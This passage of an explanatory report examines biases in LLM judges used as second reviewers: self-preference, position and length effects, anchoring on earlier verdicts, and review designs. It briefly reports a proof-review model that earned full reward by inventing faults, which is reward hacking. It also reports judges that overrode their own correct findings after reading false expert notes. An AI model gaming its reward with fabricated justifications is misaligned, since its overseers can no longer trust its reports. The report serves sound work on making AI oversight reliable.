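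A judge can also come to favour the answers of a model it learned from. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes this bias in judges that learned from a stronger model's evaluations.

### Model-assisted reviews of model-assisted papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this kind of favour in real peer reviews. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which texts a model had helped to write. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

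| | Unassisted review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unassisted paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Assisted reviews seem to give assisted papers an extra 0.38 points. But when the researchers compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had both, this advantage fell to 0.10 points and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

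The likely explanation is that assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general. Where another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than unassisted ones. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of that group but 2.2% of the papers rated 8 or more, so they benefited more often from the leniency. In one analysis, assisted reviews favoured assisted papers of middling quality by about an extra 0.5 points. This effect disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, but with only 131 assisted papers in that range, they could not rule out a small one.

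The researchers also had GPT-4o review ICLR papers without human help. It rated assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and unassisted papers 1.62 points higher. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and any reviewer who does that will exceed the human scores most on the weakest papers. The larger gap for assisted papers is therefore not necessarily favouritism.

These results concern reviews, but they do not measure self-preference in the strict sense, because the word-frequency method cannot show whether the same model helped with both the paper and the review. In addition, the reviewers were judging papers, whereas a second reviewer may have to grade another review.

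### Yes/no criteria and GPT-5's ratio of 20

Pombal and colleagues tested whether models still favor their own outputs when the criteria are precise. They had 12 models judge their own and each other's outputs on criteria that a program could check. Some were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and others were tests that code had to pass. The ratios below compare how often a judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met in its own outputs and in unrelated models' outputs, so 1 means no self-preference.

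For simple instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but significantly above 1 for only two. For code, it was significantly above 1 for eight judges and reached 20 for GPT-5, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct.

Both figures can be true because GPT-5 wrote little faulty code. Its code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so a judge that passed all of it would have been right 94% of the time. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%, compared with 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, which gives the ratio of 20. The accuracy figure covers about 68,000 verdicts on code from all 12 models, so those 128 mistakes lower it by only 0.2 percentage points.

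The ratio overstates GPT-5's favouritism, because strong models tend to make subtler mistakes. On tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Some of the remaining difference may come from GPT-5 misreading the same problem twice rather than from favouritism. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 missed more than a third of its own faults, which is what matters to someone relying on it as a check.

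The bias extended to related models. GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, 12 times as often as those by unrelated models. For GPT-oss-120B, this ratio was even higher for GPT-5's failures (9) than for its own (6).

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was the majority verdict of five large models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. Other models, including both Llama models, graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about following instructions, so criteria that call for interpretation need particular care.

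### What reduces the bias

The most dependable way to reduce self-preference is to keep a model from judging its own output or that of closely related models. A judge from another developer has no output of its own to favour, although it may still make the same mistakes as the first reviewer.

A panel dilutes the bias instead. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different developers by majority vote and recalculated the ratios for code:

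| Author of the code | Ratio when the author judges alone | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The researchers conclude that panels reduce self-preference without eliminating it. But GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the panel could wrongly pass its code only if at least two other judges made the same mistake. Much of the remaining 4.18 therefore probably reflects subtle faults that other judges also missed. On simple instructions, the panel did not significantly reduce the ratio for any of the five judges.

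Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of panels mainly to accurate members, but their regression does not support this because it predicts the average of the members' ratios when each judges alone, not the panel's ratio. More accurate judges, such as GPT-5, actually had higher ratios.

Replacing two words takes little effort, but the gain is small. It also makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Mahbub and Feng found that accuracy across all cases, whether the judge's own answer was right or wrong, rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including a drop of 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Changing a word in a safety review could also alter a finding.

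Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the judge's instructions instead. They first measured the bias on pairs of answers of about equal quality, whose average scores from two other models differed by at most 0.25 out of ten. A judge saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given answer 43.4% of the time, so its bias was 30.7 percentage points. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models', including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a bias of −22.9 points.

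Subtracting the second percentage mainly corrects for indecision, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences for style or length. A judge that favors long answers will choose the longer of two other models' answers, but either may be longer, so the preference averages out across those comparisons. If the judge also writes long answers, the preference will still raise its measured bias.

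Their remedy is to have the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority choice. Across four models with a high bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, to about 9 points. The other three improved by 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before its verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it slightly. Pombal and colleagues likewise found no reduction when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer.

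## Effects of position, length and wording

A judge with no preference for its own text can still prefer an answer because it comes first, is longer or has neater formatting. Order matters whenever a judge compares two items, for example when a second reviewer picks the better of two reviews. Length, formatting and wording can also change the grade of a single review.

### Flip rate and average bias

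To detect a position effect, researchers show a judge the same two items in both orders. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred item changes after the swap, and *consistency* under swapped order is one minus the flip rate. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists other names for the same measures, including "conflict rate" for the flip rate. *Position bias* is the judge's average lean towards one position:

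position bias = |share of verdicts for the item shown first − 0.5|

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of reviews in both orders, never declare a tie, and flip on 20 pairs. On a flipped pair, a judge picks the same position both times. On the other 80 pairs, a judge picks the same review both times, and so picks each position once.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistent pairs | 80 | 80 |
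| Flipped pairs, first position wins twice | 20 | 10 |
| Flipped pairs, second position wins twice | 0 | 10 |
| Verdicts for the first position, out of 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Position bias | 0.10 | 0 |

Judge B has no average position bias because its flips cancel out, but its choice still changes with the order on a fifth of the pairs. Without ties, position bias is half the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip, so it cannot exceed half the total flip rate.

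### Position bias in 21 judges

In the study of 21 judges that also compared raw agreement with kappa, Norman and colleagues found position biases on MT-Bench from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The developer's name was a poor guide, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125. The researchers also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times. They measured how well each judge agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which they call test-retest reliability. These are five of the results:

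| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The two judges that most consistently gave the same verdict when rerun, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the strongest position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent across reruns, so a team that only checks whether its second reviewer gives the same verdict twice would miss this bias.

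Some of the published position biases are larger than the flip rates allow. Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% should limit its bias to about 0.095, and nine of the 17 judges exceed their limit. Ties may partly explain this, because a tie lowers the first position's share of wins without favouring the second. The exact biases are therefore uncertain, but the main finding doesn't depend on them. Qwen's verdicts hardly changed when it saw the same order again, but they changed on 19% of pairs when the order changed.

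Minimax M2.7 resembles Judge B in the example, with a flip rate similar to Qwen's but little average bias. It was also less stable, as its reported self-consistency implies that two runs on the same input differed on about 11% of pairs. Much of its flip rate may therefore be random.

Norman and colleagues used one prompt and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so other set-ups could give different results. Flip rates are higher on some other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how models judge advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average flip rate of 31%, and the most stable judge changed 24% of its verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% to 76% for three small models.

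### How strongly judges lean, and which way

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, explain why separating a judge's preference from its position bias takes both orders. In their model, θ is how much the judge prefers answer A for its content, and β is how much it favours whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that it chooses A over B are then

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

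Adding the log-odds of choosing A in the two orders and dividing by four gives θ, the preference for A. Subtracting the log-odds when A is second from the log-odds when A is first and dividing by four gives β, the preference for the first position. Suppose a judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so θ is 0.65 and β is 0.45. Without the position effect, the log-odds would be 2θ, and the judge would choose A about 79% of the time. Testing only with A first would not distinguish a strong preference for A from a strong preference for the first position.

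The researchers applied this model to three judges comparing summaries. All three favoured the second position, but by very different amounts. The last column shows what each β implies for two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

| Judge | β | Chooses the second of two equal summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |

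Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges cancels out their biases. This worked with simulated judges that had opposite biases, but it cannot work with three judges that all favour the second position.

The same model's position bias can also differ greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in the study by Norman and colleagues. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, because Zhang and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer with no reasoning. The direction of the bias can even reverse. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among the pairs it judged inconsistently, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essays. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

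### Close pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that flip rates are a poor measure of how well a judge ranks texts, because most flips occur on pairs of similar quality. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one text beats another is the logistic function of the gap in quality between them. With a gap of 0.1, the better text should win only 52% of the time, so a flip is unsurprising and does little harm to a ranking. A flip is much stronger evidence of a fault in the judge when the gap is 3, because the better text should then win 95% of the time.

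Six small models judged pairs of texts from the two collections in both orders. The researchers used the verdicts to rank the texts, then compared these rankings with human ones. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of all pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the human one about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

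Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, overall consistency correlated with ranking quality at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90. Twelve results from six related models are limited evidence, but they suggest that a team should examine flips on clearly different items first. The argument applies only to rankings built from many comparisons, because a team choosing between two particular reviews of similar quality has no other comparisons to average out the error.

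### Random instability

A judge's verdict can also change when the input stays the same, because models normally generate text partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls this randomness, and a temperature of zero removes most of it.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated position effects from random changes in verdicts. They had four small open models judge 100 pairs of answers with random word choice switched off. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the model, so these changes were due to position.

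Verdicts can vary considerably at ordinary settings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that question. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate too, although it does not isolate the effect of swapping the answers' order. The average was 2.9% for the 14 most stable questions and 23.6% for the other 15. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

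Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change if the judge ran again. Two single runs would disagree more often, on roughly a fifth of questions, because either run could give the unusual verdict. But Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs, so the figures include some position effects and overstate pure noise.

Repeated voting reduces this noise. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs. For the less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

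Taking a majority vote over repeated runs does not remove a judge's bias and can strengthen it. If a judge picks the first of two equally good reviews 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs in the same order will favour the first review 75% of the time. Repeated runs should therefore be split evenly between the two orders.

The wording of the instructions can also change the verdict. Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. A team that edits its second reviewer's prompt should repeat its tests.

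### Judging both orders

The standard remedy for position effects is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of judgements. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the method with five models on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement with human labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but only the largest rise, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of comparisons.

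LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differed lowered accuracy on this set for all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The drop is mostly a result of the scoring, which always counts a tie as wrong. When a judge's verdict changes with the order, one of the two orders gives the right answer, so a single run on such pairs is right half the time on average.

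Soumik therefore advises against swapping the order for high-stakes evaluation. That advice does not suit a system with human reviewers. If the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict, the judge is no better than chance on that pair, and a person can decide it instead.

A model can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. On JudgeBench, the four small models that Shaik and colleagues tested were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where they picked the same answer both times.

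A better prompt can reduce the number of conflicting verdicts that swapping the order produces. When Soumik asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning as well as judging both orders, Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell to 12.5%. Its agreement with humans rose to 69.5%, compared with 58.0% for a basic prompt in one order.

Another approach is to predict which verdicts will flip when the answers are swapped, and swap only those pairs. Shaik and colleagues trained probes to predict this from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. The probes' AUROC was 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for a combination of simpler signals such as stated confidence and answer length. The method requires access to those activations, and the researchers have not measured how many judgements it would avoid.

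### Length and formatting

Swapping the order of the answers does little to reduce biases other than position bias, since a judge that prefers long answers will choose the longer one in either position. In Soumik's tests, swapping changed the measured preference for formatted text by at most 0.06 and for longer text by at most 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A preference for longer answers that are no better is called *verbosity bias*. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found signs of it in all the judges they tested with padded answers, although GPT-4 was much less susceptible than the others. Norman and colleagues now report almost none, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with research from around 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to such effects. They caution that their result covers only one prompt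 and one way of measuring length.

Correlations this small are odd, because chance alone would typically produce one between 0.01 and 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. Longer answers are also sometimes more thorough, so even an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often. A problem in the calculation could have hidden a real effect.

Soumik's more controlled test included five of the same models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 50 answers to be about 2.8 times as long without adding facts. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

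| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer text (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Fifty pairs are too few to tell the two negative length scores from zero, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly positive, so some judges still have a length bias. All five also preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

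Formatting had a larger effect than length in four of the five judges. Four of the judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. People may also find formatted text easier to read, but two human annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs.

### Reviews with the same content in different words

These experiments compare chatbot answers, but a second reviewer may have to grade a single written review. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such grades depend on wording. They used 674 human reviews of papers at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and 4,044 versions rewritten by language models, about six per review. The rewrites were meant to change the wording and style but keep every judgement, argument and recommendation.

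GPT-5-mini graded the originals and rewrites on 29 metrics from four earlier projects (ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer). The researchers left out metrics meant to measure style, such as clarity. For each remaining metric, they ran separate statistical tests of whether rewriting systematically changed the scores and whether the average change was negligible, defined as less than 0.2 standard deviations of the individual changes.

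Scores on 23 of the 29 metrics changed systematically, and only the other six passed the test for a negligible change. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Scale | Average change | Standard deviation of changes | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.38 | 0.31 | Changed |
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0–100 | +5.57 | 3.09 | Changed |
| Relevance (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.01 | 0.06 | Changed |
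| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.06 | 0.15 | Changed |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.19 | 0.78 | Changed |
| Actionability (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.06 | Negligible |
| Number of insights (ReviewEval) | Count | −0.36 | 4.58 | Negligible |

The size of the change matters more than the count of 23. A shift of 0.01 on a five-point scale makes no practical difference, but one of 1.19 points out of ten could easily move a review across a pass mark.

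Rewriting usually raised scores on the first three sets of metrics but lowered them on ScholarPeer, which compares each review with a human-written one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewriting made the reviews less similar to the human-written ones. Whether polishing a review raises or lowers its score therefore depends on how the grader works.

The changes could partly reflect lost content. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs, two students per pair, and in 94% of their judgements both versions gave an author equivalent feedback. But lost content would not explain why the rewrites scored higher on comprehensiveness. Language models wrote all the rewrites, so the grader may also favour text of that kind. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a preference for clear or fluent writing.

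The six metrics that passed cover fairly concrete matters, such as criticism of the paper or actionable suggestions. But three of them got a different classification when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the grader. The three that passed with both graders all came from ReviewEval.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that individual grades are stable. Rewriting lowered the number of insights by only 0.36 on average, but the standard deviation was 4.58, so the count for a single review often changed by several. As with Judge B's flips, changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of the changes may be random, and grading the same text twice would show how many.

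### Testing a second reviewer that grades reviews

Before using a second reviewer to grade reviews, a team should test it on a sample of real ones:

- Grade each review several times without changing anything, to measure random instability.
- Grade rewrites that keep the meaning, including some by people, and record both the average change and how many pass or fail decisions change.
- Add padding without new points, and separately add or remove headings and bullet points.
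- If the reviewer compares two reviews, swap their order and record the flip rate and its direction, separately for close and clearly different pairs.
- Remove a correct objection or insert a false one while keeping the style the same, and check that the grade falls.

The last test is essential because a reviewer that gave every review the same grade would pass all the others.

Suppose a second reviewer grades 200 reviews. When it grades the same reviews again, six pass or fail decisions change, three in each direction. When it grades reworded versions, 24 change, 21 of them from fail to pass. About six of those 24 changes are random, so wording probably accounts for the other 18, mostly by helping weak reviews pass. If removing a correct objection lowers only ten of the 200 grades, the reviewer responds more to style than to substance, and the team should not rely on its approval.

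## Whether the second reviewer should see the first verdict

A second reviewer must read a review to grade it, but reading it may pull the second verdict towards the first, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A designer can prevent anchoring by keeping the second reviewer *blind* to the first verdict, but a blind reviewer cannot check the first reviewer's reasons and may miss evidence the first reviewer found.

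### Random prior scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mentioning an earlier score changes the score a judge gives. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added the attempt number, a statement that the text was a revision, and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The experiment produced 185,271 valid scores.

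Seven of the eight models gave clearly lower scores when they saw the added details. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

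The prior score may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and to 4.36 when it also included the attempt number and prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect there as one of 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. If that relationship was linear, a prior score of 3.9 hardly changed the result, while one of 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8 points.

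The researchers used the same summary to test two remedies. The total drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to reason through each criterion, and 0.46 with a warning to disregard prior scores. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer made a difference. These results come from one model and one text, so they are weak evidence about either remedy in general.

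Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a company that checks messaging campaigns against its rules. An older model had misclassified 222 campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it judged blind, but only 25 when the prompt included the wrong label. The researchers also supplied wrong labels for 167 other campaigns that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly when blind, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of them (10%). The warning helped more here, reducing such switches to 4%.

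GPT-4.1 repeated the older model's wrong label on 66% of the 222 errors when it had not seen that label and on 82% when it had. Comparing the two models' labels would therefore have revealed 34% of the errors when GPT-4.1 had not seen the older model's label, but only 18% when it had.

### Judges that can check the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can inspect the work for themselves resist a false verdict. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganising files or moving data. The judges could run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own.

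The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. In most of the wrong reversals by the two Claude judges (67% and 75%), the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

A favourable note can also cut an investigation short. When one judge was told that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls and gave 95 out of 100 to an analysis of 12 invented employees. Without the note, it made 30 calls, found the real database of about 300,000 employees and gave the analysis 25.

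In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that a fault was present swayed the judge far more than one asking it to check for the fault. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most influence and those attributed to an earlier model judge had the least, though their effect was still substantial. A second reviewer that knows it is reading another model's review may therefore be less easily swayed than these figures suggest.

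### What a real first verdict can add

These experiments exaggerate the harm in one respect. Random scores contain no information, and the company experiment supplied only wrong labels. A real first reviewer is usually right, and it may point to a passage the second would have missed.

Brown and colleagues also found that the expert's note corrected 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts, though it overturned 18% of the correct ones. In the cases they classified, about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful changes to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. Some changes of both kinds may be random, because the researchers counted any change of a pass or fail verdict as a move towards the note.

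In the 1,000-report example, only the first reviewer is wrong on 54 reports, and only the second is wrong on another 54. Suppose that seeing the first verdict affects the second reviewer as strongly as the expert's note affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changes nothing where the two already agree. The second reviewer would then abandon about 10 correct verdicts and fix about 16 wrong ones.

| | Second reviewer blind | Second reviewer sees first verdict |
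|---|---:|---:|
| Second reviewer right | 900 | 906 |
| Disagreements | 108 | 82 |
| First reviewer's 100 errors revealed | 54 | 44 |
| Both wrong | 46 | 56 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 5.2% | 6.1% |

Seeing the first verdict makes the second reviewer slightly more accurate but a worse check on the first. The two reviewers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because the second reviewer is sometimes repeating the first verdict.

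### Blind and sighted marking in examinations

Examination boards also have to choose whether a second examiner sees the first examiner's marks. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, compared the two methods on 200 Classical Greek and 200 English scripts from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually take at 16. In each subject, two experienced examiners each re-marked 100 clean scripts and 100 that showed the original marks and comments.

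| Compared with the original mark | Greek, blind | Greek, sighted | English, blind | English, sighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exactly the same mark | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Difference above 10% of the mark range | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

In English, the examiners gave an average of 3.2 marks more than the original marker when marking blind, but only 0.7 more when they could see the original mark and comments. Between them, the examiners marked the same scripts under both conditions, so seeing the original marking must have influenced them. Vidal Rodeiro points out that this influence could be good or bad. The examiners may have deferred to the earlier mark, or they may have learned from the comments why it was justified. Seeing the original marks and comments did not save time.

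*Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, compared the accuracy of different review methods. Thirty-two examiners re-marked scripts from three exams, and the researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging several blind marks. The original marks were within two marks of this estimate 74% of the time. Having two examiners mark blind and then discuss their differences was the most accurate method, at 86%. Sighted review came second, about five or six percentage points lower, followed by a blind re-mark by one examiner.

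Sighted review came second even though the yardstick consists of blind marks and so favours the blind methods, which counts in sighted review's favour. But the single blind mark replaced the original, leaving one examiner's opinion, whereas a sighted reviewer could draw on two. The result is therefore evidence against discarding the first verdict, but not against a blind check that keeps both.

Ofqual also describes a 2012 study by Billington of how senior examiners monitor their assistants. When the senior examiners could see the assistants' marks, the monitoring appeared to overestimate the assistants' accuracy. A team risks the same mistake if it measures its first reviewer by how often a second reviewer agrees after seeing the first verdict.

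### Results from models that grade judgments

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) had models grade 350 written judgments by GPT-4o-mini. Each judgment compared two answers to a question from JudgeBench, and 61.7% of them picked the right answer. The researchers kept only the judgments that the graders scored above 4.5 out of 5.

| Graders | Share of kept judgments that were right |
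|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, one overall score | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after sharing their scores | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, independently | 77.3% |

The two-model versions kept a judgment only if both graders approved it. The pair did worse when the models saw each other's scores, and Li and colleagues suggest that discussion made the models' opinions converge. The sample is small, and the percentages don't show how many correct judgments the graders rejected, so a strict filter could score well while keeping very few judgments.

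The grader also has to be capable enough. When Llama 3.1 8B graded its own judgments, the share that were right rose only from 50.3% to 51.8%. With GPT-4o as the grader, it rose to 67.8%.

Grading a review and judging the work again can complement each other. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to review mathematical proofs and found that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. They added a second model that reads the review and checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. The average quality of the reviews, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but that model's grades were also part of the training reward.

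Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But a model that only checks reported faults will miss any that the review left out. Their system for labelling new proofs therefore generates several independent reviews of each proof and sends the checker only the reviews that report a fault.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared independent checks with criticism of an earlier check. In one method, a model checked a mathematical solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. In another, it checked the solution once, criticised its own check and wrote a revised version. The researchers used the results to train other models to find mistakes, and the models trained on the majority votes performed best. The 16 checks took far more computation than the single check and revision, so the comparison was uneven.

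The study also suggests that correct information can anchor a judge. Giving the checker the right final answer produced slightly worse training data than the independent votes did (models trained on the data scored 66.4 and 67.5, respectively). The researchers attribute this to the checker accepting flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong.

### Four designs

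The choice of design determines what a team can learn from the second reviewer.

| Design | What the second reviewer sees | What the team can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-judging | The work | Agreement between separate verdicts, and points the first review left out |
| Verdict removed | The work and the review's points, without its score or label | Whether the points are true, and whether they lead to the same verdict |
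| Full review | The work and the whole review | Whether the points are true and justify the verdict |
| Two stages | The work, then the whole review | All of these, and how the review changes the second verdict |

Removing the verdict doesn't fully hide it, because a review with eight objections and no praise is obviously unfavourable. It may help to turn the points into questions, such as "Does the report describe the failed tests?", since Brown and colleagues found that requests to check had much less effect than assertions. A team can also show the conclusion without the reasons. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents whose tools return false results, a fresh reviewer sees only the problem and the disputed result.

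A second model grades the full review best when it is asked a narrow question. The grading prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, instructs the model to compare the faults in a review with those that experts found, rather than re-grade the proof. This avoids a second opinion on the proof, but it requires expert annotations, which a team will have only for a sample of its reports.

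The two-stage design suits most safety reviews, because it gives the team an independent verdict and a check of the reasons:

1. The second reviewer judges the report blind, and a program saves its verdict and reasons.
2. It then reads the first review, checks each point against the report and gives a final verdict. It must cite evidence in the report for any change.
3. The team calculates agreement and error correlation from the saved blind verdicts only.
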